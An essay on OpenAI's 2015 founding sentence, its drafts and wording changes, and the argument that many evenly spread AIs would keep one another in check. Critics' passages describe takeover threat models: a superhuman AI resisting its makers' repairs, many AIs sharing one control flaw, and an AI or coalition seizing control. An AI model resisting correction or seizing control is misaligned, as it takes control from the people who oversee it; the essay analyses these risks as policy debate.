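# OpenAI's 2015 claim that AI should extend individual human wills and be spread evenly

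## Background: why OpenAI was founded and what "open" could mean

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a non-profit research laboratory, which its founders announced on 11 December 2015. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a return for anyone. It added that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

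The co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that funds and coaches start-ups. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher who had worked at Google, became research director. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. The other seven founding members were engineers and scientists.

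Musk, Altman, Brockman and a handful of other backers, including the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel and the cloud business Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion. Fortune (2015) described the money as "donated" on launch day, which overstates it. OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the sum in the next few years, and the journalist Steven Levy, in a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Open AI*, wrote of pledges payable over a long period. The figure was Musk's idea. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects founders' emails that a later lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog posts made public. In an email to Brockman on 22 November 2015, Musk wrote that $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", proposed announcing a billion, and offered to cover whatever the others did not. The number was therefore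 partly a signal to recruits and rivals. The difference between money pledged and money received would matter once computing became expensive.

In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI said it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents it had with the world. But the announcement set no rule about what researchers had to publish or when.

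### The technology the founders had in mind

AI systems in 2015 were narrow. They could label the objects in a photograph or translate a sentence, but a program that played superb chess could do nothing else, because it worked by searching through a huge number of moves. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the announcement, looked ahead to systems that would "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task". Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. A single AGI could draft a contract, find a bug in a bank's software and plan a chemistry experiment. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

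Training and running AI takes computing power, or compute, most of which comes from chips called graphics processing units. Researchers often measure compute in floating point operations, the calculations a computer performs, as the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. In early 2016, Sutskever saw a lack of ideas as a bigger obstacle than compute. He wrote to Musk on 19 February that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas", that ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of machines helped but were less important. This partly explains why so many of the early emails are about hiring and salaries.

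Before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought a machine was more likely to be indifferent to people than evil, and to use up resources they depended on while pursuing some other goal. The task of making a very capable AI do what people intend is called the control problem. Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explained it in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) with the example of Google Maps, which still occasionally told people to drive off a cliff after years of work by excellent engineers. Google could patch the program, but an AI more capable than the people who built it might not let them change it.

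The faster AI improves, the less time anyone would have for patching. In a fast takeoff, which Alexander calls a "hard takeoff", AI goes from modest to superhuman ability too quickly for others to catch up. In his example, a program is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February, it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. Altman had no firm view on speed. He wrote that progress might suddenly "go vertical", or that people might barely notice it happening.

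Musk was also interested in brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. One example is an implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor by imagining a hand movement. Inverse reported that Musk wanted something much more ambitious, which would put benevolent AI into the brain of anyone who chose to have it.

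Not everyone in the field shared these worries. *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* (Lashinsky, 2015) describes a dispute from that March between Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* Altman had recommended, and Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute for the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Bostrom doubted that people could keep a superintelligence locked up. Etzioni replied that AI "won't exterminate us" and would help people solve real problems. OpenAI's founders were closer to Bostrom on the danger, but they came to their own view that AI should be spread evenly.

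### Google, DeepMind and the fear of a single winner

The company they had in mind was Google. In 2010 the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis and two colleagues had started DeepMind, a London laboratory, to build AGI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that draws on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that Thiel became its first major investor and that Musk invested to be closer to the technology. Google confirmed the purchase of DeepMind on 27 January 2014. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites press reports from the time that put the price at $400 million to $500 million, while Metz and colleagues give Google's offer as $650 million. Hassabis and his co-founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI work.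 Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept these conditions. Musk made a profit on the sale but was left with no control over DeepMind.

Google had also paid $44 million in an auction to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor, and two of his graduate students, including Sutskever, after their 2012 paper showed how well a neural network could recognise common objects. By 2015, Google employed a large part of the talent that the founders thought decisive.

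On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, staffed with many of the top fifty or so people in the field, in which the technology would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest", and Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

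Altman did not say what was wrong with Google in his email of 25 May, but he came closer in his launch-day interview with Levy, which Alexander quotes at length. He said that a company like Google has shareholders to enrich, and that he did not want AI to end up as one entity "a million times more powerful than any human". Musk's objection was partly to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Metz and colleagues recount a party in July 2015 at which Page told Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, and Musk later called this "the last straw". In their account, the quarrel and the loss of DeepMind led Musk to build his own laboratory. But the emails show that Musk had agreed to Altman's outline in June,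 before the party, so the quarrel may well have hardened his commitment to a project that was already under way.

By the following winter Musk's fear had become acute. He wrote on 19 February 2016 that the chance of DeepMind succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Three days later, in an exchange with Brockman about pay, he said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, given "their one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is a rival's hasty, private description, and it is weak evidence of what anyone at DeepMind believed. DeepMind's founders had made its sale conditional on an independent board, which suggests that they did not want one mind to rule the world. Musk attended the board's first meeting, held next to his office at SpaceX on 14 August 2015, but it did not reassure him. More than ten years later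 he still gave the same motive. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports him saying that he backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI. The emails are better evidence of his motive, because he wrote them before his lawsuit gave him a reason to stress it.

Alexander thought the fear of Google was overdone. He pointed out that Microsoft had once seemed to have a hold over all of computing through Windows, until Apple and Google outcompeted it. Governments also break up or regulate companies that grow too strong. To escape that, a company would need AI that improved quickly enough to defeat the US military before officials had time to respond. That would be a fast takeoff, the case in which he thought giving everyone the research would be most dangerous. But a company could also build up a lead over several years,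 without a fast takeoff, if its government was slow to act or liked having the leader at home.

### Five things "open" can mean

Suppose a laboratory has built a model that translates French into English, and wants to be open about it. It could do any of the following:

- It could publish a paper that explains how the model works and how well it translates. Another team could then try to rebuild the model, provided that it had the data and the compute.
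- It could release its code, the human-readable instructions for training and running the model. This saves the other team a lot of work, but code for training a model is not a trained model, and the team would still have to find the data and pay for the training.
- It could let anyone download the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anybody with a good enough computer could then run the translator, alter it and keep it. A model released in this way is an open-weight model, whether or not its code and training data are public.
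- It could offer hosted access. The model stays on the laboratory's computers, people send in French and get English back, and the laboratory sets the terms and can change them.
- It could share the benefits. People might get cheaper translated books, or a payment from the profits, without ever touching the model.

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, separates openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that a single scale from closed to open can't describe a system adequately, because a developer can open one component and keep another closed, for instance by releasing the weights but not the training data. They cite a scale by the researcher Irene Solaiman with six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, where hosted access and downloadable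 weights are separate levels.

The step from hosted access to released weights matters most for who holds power over an AI system. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) classes a model that outsiders can reach only through hosted access as closed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that hosts its model can fix a fault for every user at once, but no one can recall all the copies after a public release. Download sites can remove theirs, but anyone who saved the file still has it and can remove its safeguards far more easily than those of a hosted model. So no one can take the model away from people who saved it, whether they are ordinary users or criminals.

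Some people would not call a model open just because its weights can be downloaded. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) defines fully open source AI as including the training data and everything else an outsider needs to reproduce the system independently. At the other extreme, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), an interview study, describes a basic kind of openness that requires only that a tool be free of charge. A free chatbot with secret inner workings meets that standard but almost no other. Releasing the weights of an old model also gives outsiders much less than releasing those of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at the time.

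Neither Bostrom's forms of openness nor Solaiman's scale includes a share in the benefits. Papers, code, weights and hosted access are things a developer lets people see or use, whereas a share in the benefits concerns who ends up better off. A company could spread the gains widely without disclosing anything, or it could publish everything and leave most people no better off because they lack the compute to use it.

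The founders moved between these meanings from the beginning. The announcement covers papers, code and patents, but does not mention weights or hosted access. Altman went further when he told Levy that the AI would be "open source and useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google". Open source does not make an AI usable by everyone, since a person who has the code but no compute cannot run it. In private he had been more guarded. In June he told Musk that they would keep discussing what to open-source and what not to, and in November he planned a bylaw that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. On 2 January 2016, Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it existed. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although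 sharing was the right strategy for the time being, and Musk replied "Yup".

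## The founding sentence: its drafts, its changed wording and its three claims

One sentence in the announcement explains the purpose of OpenAI's openness. Invoking "the spirit of liberty", the founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that people should have it "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". This founding sentence, which is 24 words long on OpenAI's website, makes three separate claims about who should direct AI and who should have it. Several outlets that quoted it in December 2015 gave it a different ending.

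### From an email in June to the launch

The idea goes back to an email of 24 June 2015, in which Altman wrote to Musk about individual empowerment and a distributed future. He added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but he did not explain why spreading AI would be safer or what an empowered individual could do with it.

Altman's plan for running the laboratory, by contrast, gave control to a small group. In the email, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces, a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. So there were already two answers to who would direct AI: the people using it, or a small board acting on everyone's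 behalf.

In November the founders were still looking for a name. Musk favoured "Freemind". Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet, reports that he meant it as a counterweight to DeepMind and wanted digital intelligence to be free to everyone. Brockman preferred "Cogito", Latin for "I think". In an email published by Internal Tech Emails, he told Musk that it had "a nice individualistic feel to it". Musk replied that most people would not get the Latin, "but the ones we want to join will". They used neither name, but their reasons for suggesting them already contained both halves of the founding sentence, the wish for everyone to have AI and the wish for it to serve the individual mind.

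Musk and Altman wrote the surviving drafts on the morning of 8 December, three days before the launch. Musk sent his version at 9:29, and Altman sent a revision 65 minutes later. Musk told Altman that it was "super important" to get the opening right, because everyone would read it and the press would mostly quote it, and that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. The founding sentence was therefore meant partly to recruit, which is a reason not to expect philosophical precision from it.

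| Version | Whose will | How AI is spread |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's email, 24 June 2015 | "individual empowerment" | "the distributed version of the future" |
| Musk's draft, 8 December, 9:29 am | "all individual human wills", and a future "desired by the sum of humanity" | "as broadly as possible", with power "not overly concentrated" |
| Altman's revision, 8 December, 10:34 am | "individual human wills" | "as broadly as possible", and not "in the hands of the few" |
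| Announcement as copied at launch | "individual human wills" | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
| OpenAI's website in 2026 | "individual human wills" | "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" |

In Musk's draft, spreading AI is a means to an end. The company would disseminate the technology, "ensuring" that its power did not become too concentrated and that it developed towards the future people wanted. Altman cut "ensuring", which removed the causal claim and left two things that the founders believed AI should be, with no account of how one led to the other. He also cut "all" before "individual human wills". An AI that served only some people's wills would have fallen short of Musk's wording, but after Altman's cut only the words about distribution indicated that everyone should be included.

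The word "evenly" is in neither draft, and adding it raised the standard considerably. If ten thousand companies had powerful AI and everyone else had a weak version, AI would not be in the hands of the few, so Altman's revision would be satisfied, but the distribution would not be even. The archive has no draft from the three days between his revision and the launch, so it does not show who added the word.

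Brockman and Sutskever signed the announcement, but the phrases about individual wills and the spirit of liberty first appear in Musk's draft. Musk later testified that he had "reviewed and drafted part of the announcement" (Robertson, 2026), and the emails support his account. He also wrote the line about disseminating AI "as broadly as possible", which PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* credits Altman with adding. An hour later, Altman moved those words into a sentence about the freedom that came from having no financial obligations.

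### "As is possible safely"

On launch day, Conn (2015) reproduced the full text in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The founding sentence there ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The same ending appears in Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* and AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015). Future Timeline (2015) was still quoting it on 16 December.

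Two other quotations from that week leave out "safely". One is in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), dated 11 December, and the other is in Scott Alexander's essay of 17 December. Both join the end of the founding sentence to a different passage, so loose editing could explain the omission. But cutting only "safely" would have left "as is possible", and both quotations have "as possible", as OpenAI's website does now. OpenAI may have had two wordings in circulation from the first day, or Alexander may have copied a quotation that someone had already altered. The quotations don't show when or why OpenAI changed its page.

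The missing word, "safely", changes what OpenAI had committed itself to. If a laboratory built a program that was very good at designing viruses, it could keep the program to itself and still keep a promise that included "safely". That matches the founders' private plans, since Altman wanted a bylaw to control dangerous releases and Sutskever expected to share less as AI advanced. When the word is left out, the only limit is what is possible, and it is possible to release almost anything. The wording on OpenAI's website is therefore a bolder promise than its founders seem to have intended, and the company's later secrecy looks like a sharper break with that wording than with the version most outlets quoted.

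Years later, OpenAI added and removed the same word in the mission statement that American non-profits must include in their tax returns. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, read OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 and found that it inserted "safely" before "benefits humanity" in 2022, then deleted it in 2024 along with nearly all the rest of the statement. These edits were only to the tax returns, so they do not help to date the change on OpenAI's website.

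### Three claims that can come apart

The founding sentence contains a claim about will, a claim about breadth and a claim about evenness:

- An AI should carry out the will of the individual who uses it.
- Many people should have AI.
- The people who have AI should have it in similar strength.

Any of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a president has the only powerful AI in the world, and it does exactly what he asks. The AI extends an individual human will, but nobody else has anything like it.

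Or suppose a company gives a free assistant to two billion people. When a user asks for a cheap hotel, the assistant recommends whichever chain pays the company the most. The company keeps a much stronger model for its own staff. The AI is spread broadly, but the assistant does not carry out its users' wills, and the staff have far more power than the public.

For evenness alone, picture five governments with equally strong military AIs, each built to follow a fixed doctrine that no minister or general can override. None of the five can overpower another. Yet almost everyone on Earth has no AI, and the machines carry out nobody's will. (This works only because evenness compares the people or bodies that have AI. Across the whole population, equal strength would bring breadth with it, unless nobody had any AI at all.)

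The founders gave a reason for spreading AI widely and evenly, but hardly any for tying it to its user's will. In March 2016 a Wired fact checker asked Brockman whether putting the most sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection. He drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that "using AI to extend individual human wills" was the most promising path because many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. This argument requires many AIs of similar strength, but they need not each obey a private individual. An AI that followed a court's orders or a sensible set of rules could restrain a bad actor just as well.

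The founders also changed what they wanted to distribute, from AI itself in December 2015 to its benefits six months later. On 20 June 2016, Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk signed a statement of technical goals that described the mission as ensuring that "AI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2016). A laboratory that kept its AI to itself and paid everyone on Earth the same dividend would meet the June standard but satisfy none of the three claims in the founding sentence.

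Fortune (2026) found the new wording in OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 and 2017, and it stayed on the form until OpenAI cut the mission to one sentence in 2024. On an early mission page, written when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI also promised that the benefits of AGI would be spread evenly. In its Charter, a statement of principles that followed two years of work on strategy, OpenAI listed "broadly distributed benefits" first and committed to using any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. That commitment concerns what the holder of the technology will do for other people, whereas the founding sentence was about other people having the technology themselves.

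### What an extension of the will would have to be

Musk touched on the phrase in his launch-day interview with Steven Levy, part of which Alexander reproduced in *Should AI Be Open?*. He said that many AIs were probably better than a few, then added that it was "also good" to link AI to what individual people want, as far as possible. The "also" suggests that he saw this link as a further advantage, separate from the number of AIs. The founding sentence leaves out his qualification about how far the link was possible.

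On the plainest reading, an extension of the will is a tool that does what it is told. Altman still described AI in roughly this way in September 2025, when he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that AIs "don't do anything unless you ask" (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). But people rarely say everything they mean. Someone who tells a household robot to clear the table, for example, does not want it to throw away the leftover dinner with the napkins.

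OpenAI's first measure of progress reflected this. In the technical goals of June 2016, the founders said they would measure how well an agent achieved "its user's intended goal" in a wide range of settings, such as games, robotics and language tasks. They also planned a language agent that would ask for clarification when an instruction was ambiguous. The word "intended" makes the task much harder, because the machine has to infer what the user wants from what the user says. With this measure, a laboratory could also test the founding sentence's claim about the will, at least for small tasks.

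An agent loyal to its user would go further and act without waiting for an order, as a good lawyer or accountant does. It might renew an insurance policy that was about to lapse. But people want different things at different times. If a man asks his AI to help him stop gambling and later tells it to place a bet, an obedient tool would place the bet, but a loyal agent would have to decide which of the two instructions is his will. The phrase "individual human wills" gives no guidance on that decision. If the agent refuses, it may be serving him well, but it is also overruling him, and its designers have had a say in when it should do so.

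The third possibility is that the AI becomes part of the person, so there is no instruction to misunderstand. Musk's interest in connecting brains to computers relates to this possibility.

Alexander objected that AI could be a tool or a loyal agent only if the control problem were already solved. The founders and Levy had discussed who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, he wrote, "as if it were a microwave or something". He would count it as a victory if even a villain could reliably direct the first superintelligence, because that would mean somebody had control of it. This is a strong objection to the founding sentence as a safety plan, because giving everyone an AI does nothing to make the AI do what its owner wants. If the claim about the will fails, spreading AI broadly and evenly is no longer attractive, since many people would each have an equally powerful machine that nobody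 directs.

The objection reached the founders. On 2 January 2016 someone emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned him that open-sourcing AI was no cure-all. The sender's name is blacked out in the email archive, but an index of the trial exhibits on the file-sharing site Hugging Face identifies the sender as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. In his reply, Sutskever accepted that a safe AI might be harder to build than an unsafe one. He said it would therefore make sense to share less later, but did not discuss how an AI would come to follow its user's will.

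### The sum of humanity

Musk's draft said that AI should extend individual wills and also evolve "toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". Altman's revision left out the second standard, and no later version restored it. In the announcement's opening, OpenAI still aims to "benefit humanity as a whole", but that is a different standard, because a board of five could decide what was good for humanity without asking anyone what they wanted.

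AI can serve every individual and still fail them as a group, though Musk might understandably have thought that the two standards went together, since serving each person seems to serve the sum of them. Suppose a hundred fishing boats share one bay, and each owner tells his AI to bring in as much fish as it can. If every AI does this superbly, there will be no fish left within a few years, which none of the owners wanted. This would happen even though every owner had an equally good AI that faithfully extended his will.

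Other writers have tried to make the collective standard precise. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had matured together as a society. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) stays closer to the preferences people actually have. It defines the "will of humanity" as everyone's considered judgments about which futures they prefer, so far as those judgments lead them to act. The paper starts from the premise that humanity should choose its own future rather than hand the choice to a superintelligence. Under this definition, the fishermen would each be asked about the bay in ten years as well as today's catch, and they would probably agree to limit how much they fish.

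The drawback of a collective standard is that someone has to work out what humanity wants. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* concedes that its definition is "at best, an approximation" of something that may be unknowable. Users can't check whether an AI has correctly combined eight billion people's hopes for the future, as they can check whether it has booked the right train, and whoever combined those hopes would have a great deal of power. That was a good reason for founders who feared one company ruling everyone to prefer an individual standard. But an individual standard gave them no way to settle conflicts between individual wills.

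Altman and Brockman returned to both standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that people must preserve both "individual agency" and "humanity's control over its own future". They also favoured limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits might protect everyone, but they would also deny some individuals the stronger AI they want.

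## How many AIs were supposed to keep each other in check

The founders wanted AI spread broadly and evenly because they expected many AIs of similar strength to keep one another in check. According to this balance argument, if a criminal, a dictator or a runaway machine became a threat, the other AIs, most of them controlled by decent people, could together stop it.

They reached this view while planning the laboratory. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes a biographical account of a dinner at which they discussed whether a few AI systems run by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer, because competing systems would keep one another in check, much as people work together to stop wrongdoers. In that account, this was Musk's reason for making OpenAI truly open, since many people could then build systems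 from its source code.

On the day OpenAI launched, Steven Levy asked whether it would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used its work. Musk called this an excellent question that they had "debated quite a bit". Altman answered that decent people far outnumber villains, and that "the collective force of humanity" keeps the villains in check. He expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went "off the rails" or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Altman thus offered the same remedy for a bad person with a powerful AI and for a powerful AI that nobody controls. Musk told Levy, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

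Brockman's draft reply to Wired's fact checker in March 2016, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, added the condition that the agents have "about the same capabilities". He was also less confident than Altman had sounded. He called the idea "appealing" but wrote that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers". He said OpenAI would look for them and take the best possible action based on what it found. By June, Musk had told a conference that everyone would have "their AI agent" and that "the collective will of others" could overcome a bad actor, according to Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'*.

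Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* (2016) quotes Musk as telling Wired that nobody would want to give everyone a button that could harm the world. This contradicts what he told Levy in December, what he approved in Brockman's draft in March and what he said on stage in June. The attribution is probably wrong, and the line sounds more like something one of OpenAI's critics would say.

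### The premises, and some arithmetic

The balance argument works only if five things are true:

- **Capabilities stay close.** No AI gets so far ahead that all the others together can't match it.
- **Most holders are decent.** People who would use an AI to do serious harm are a small minority.
- **Defenders can act together.** Enough of the decent holders notice an attack and respond in time.
- **Defence is not much harder than attack.** Stopping an attack does not take vastly more effort than launching it.
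- **Each AI obeys its holder.** A decent person's AI is no help if it ignores that person.

The founders never put numbers on any of this. The following model is an original illustration, much too simple to predict anything, but it shows how the premises depend on one another. Suppose that everyone who has an AI has one of the same strength. A share b of the holders is hostile, a share a of the rest joins the defence, and stopping one unit of attack takes k units of defence. The defenders then have a strength of a(1 − b) and need kb, so the balance holds when

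a(1 − b) ≥ kb, or equivalently b ≤ a/(k + a).

| Defence needed per unit of attack (k) | Largest hostile share if all decent holders act (a = 1) | Largest hostile share if one in ten acts (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.10% |

Altman's point that most humans are good is enough only in the top row. If defence takes a hundred times the resources of attack, a world where 99 people in 100 are decent can't quite defend itself, even if all 99 help. The limit depends only on the ratio of k to a, so if nine in ten defenders don't help, the harm is the same as if attacks took a tenth of the resources.

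The same arithmetic applies to a single AI that pulls ahead. Suppose there are a million holders, one in ten of them acts, and k is 10. The 100,000 defenders can then contain a leader at most 10,000 times as strong as one of them. If the leader's strength keeps doubling while everyone else's stays the same, it passes that limit after a little over 13 doublings. That would take about 13 years if each doubling took a year, or about three months if each took a week.

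The model overstates the defenders' strength in one way, because it adds the strength of weak AIs together. A million people who can't read Chinese can't translate a Chinese letter by working together. Similarly, if the leading AI can do something that none of the others can do, their number may not matter.

### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* opens with a parable. In the 1920s, some far-sighted people worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb because uranium is scarce. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T Ford and send instructions to every household. But a bomb built slightly wrong explodes on the workbench and destroys a whole hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are gone. Sharing the design prevented a monopoly, but it made everyone's survival depend on the clumsiest builder.

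Alexander therefore thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain to worry about. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral skips the tests and so wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give the careful side a long lead. But if Dr. Good publishes everything except the finished machine, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch on an untested machine. Openness then lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace. This makes the second premise harder to satisfy than Altman supposed, because most holders must be careful as well as well-meaning, and careless people are far more common than malicious ones.

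Three months later, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He argued that the first human-level AI would need more computing power than all but a few institutions had. Such a project would be hard to hide, he wrote, and governments could stop it if the public demanded openness strongly enough. He also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good really was good. The question is fair because Alexander's alternative to openness was to trust a developer who worked in secret.

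Hibbard was right about the computing power, and Alexander has since given up part of his objection. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that he and other critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet" and had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak. Sutskever had made a similar assumption in early 2016, when he thought ideas mattered more than big clusters of machines. If so, anyone with a copy of the best AI could have run a leading laboratory. In practice, people who download a model can use it but can't easily build a better one.

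However, this only deals with a Dr. Amoral who has no money. A rival with plenty of compute can still save years by reading someone else's results. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later essay, argues that open results help institutions that may care less about safety, and that OpenAI's mere existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. One response is to publish selectively. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) suggested sharing papers and data more freely than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper alone. She also suggested publishing the code that sets an AGI's goal, so that the public could judge the goal, while withholding the code that pursues it.

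Alexander's second objection concerned how fast AI would improve. He conceded that slow improvement would probably produce many roughly equal AIs, and that OpenAI's plan made most sense in that case. But he saw reasons to expect a fast takeoff. Evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more, so a small improvement in brains seems to have brought an enormous gain in power. It took until the nineteenth century to build a vehicle as fast as a running human, and just four more years to build one twice as fast. If AI improved in the same way, there would be hardly any time between the first useful AI and the point at which "nobody 'has' the AIs at all".

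Hibbard thought a fast takeoff unlikely. The winner of the race would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, so it could not suddenly get far more out of them, and an AI would need time to learn about the world by interacting with it. But he still expected AIs to become unequal. An early leader would earn money from its intelligence and spend it on more intelligence, until a few large AIs shaped everyone's lives. This prediction is a bigger problem for the founders than Alexander's, because it contradicts the first premise without requiring a sudden jump. It has also been more accurate so far. Alexander now puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones, and says the gap has been steady for several years. No developer has pulled far ahead of the rest, but only a handful build the strongest models.

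Alexander's third objection was the control problem. A careful developer could test an AI as clever as a cow and find it safe, but a superhuman AI has many more ways to cause trouble, so the results might not carry over. It might also resist repair. Alexander compared this to how humans would fight aliens who arrived, explained that they had created humanity, and asked everyone to line up to receive a missing gene that would make them eat their children.

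In his answer to Levy, Altman gives the best reply to this, which is that if one AI goes wrong, the others can contain it. But that works only if they don't all go wrong together. If one smoke alarm in a building has a flat battery, the rest will still ring, but having fifty alarms doesn't help if they all have the same faulty sensor.

Alexander concluded that openness wasn't worth the risk, because it would protect people from a monopoly if AI developed slowly and was easy to control, but could kill everyone if it didn't. He pointed out that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly didn't press its advantage. This example only weakly supports leaving AI with one owner, because the American monopoly lasted just four years and was followed by a balance between rivals. It does give a reason not to spread AI to everyone, since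 that balance involved only a few governments, and none of them published their bomb designs.

### Bostrom on races, shared flaws and cheap attacks

Bostrom wrote that many AIs might be copies of the same template or slight variations on it, in which case "they might all contain the same control flaw". Openness makes this more likely, because laboratories can reuse published code instead of writing their own. By giving its work away, OpenAI would have increased the number of AIs but made them less varied. The founders needed the AIs to differ so that one could catch another's mistakes.

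Having many different AIs would not necessarily protect people either. Bostrom observed that having many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. Different AIs could also interact badly, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash", when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Any balance among AIs could end if one AI or a coalition of them made a decisive breakthrough.

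He described conditions under which the founders' idea might work. Developers would give their AIs different goals, no AI or group of AIs would be able to seize control, and the AIs would compete for customers by offering good deals, as companies do. But he doubted that this would last without a state strong enough to make the AIs obey the law. Otherwise people might end up like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to join a strong coalition and hope that it won. Altman's comparison with humanity has the same weakness. People contain villains largely through police, courts and armies, which are far stronger than any one citizen. So the comparison is a better argument for a well-supervised public force than for giving everybody equal strength.

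Bostrom's main worry was the race to build superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computers and data, so they stay close together. Suppose that making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead can't unless everyone else waits too. The same problem arises if safety makes an AI slower, say by a factor of a hundred. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguards. A close race therefore keeps any one AI from dominating, but it also prevents a developer from slowing down on its own.

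He also set out a model, which he called too simple to be realistic, of how openness changes who wins. Suppose that building an AI takes k separate ideas (this k is not the cost of defence), and that each researcher finds each idea at a constant rate of r per year. A lone researcher then finds any given idea within y years with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all of them with probability p^k. For a group of n people, these probabilities rise to q = 1 − e^(−nry) and q^k.

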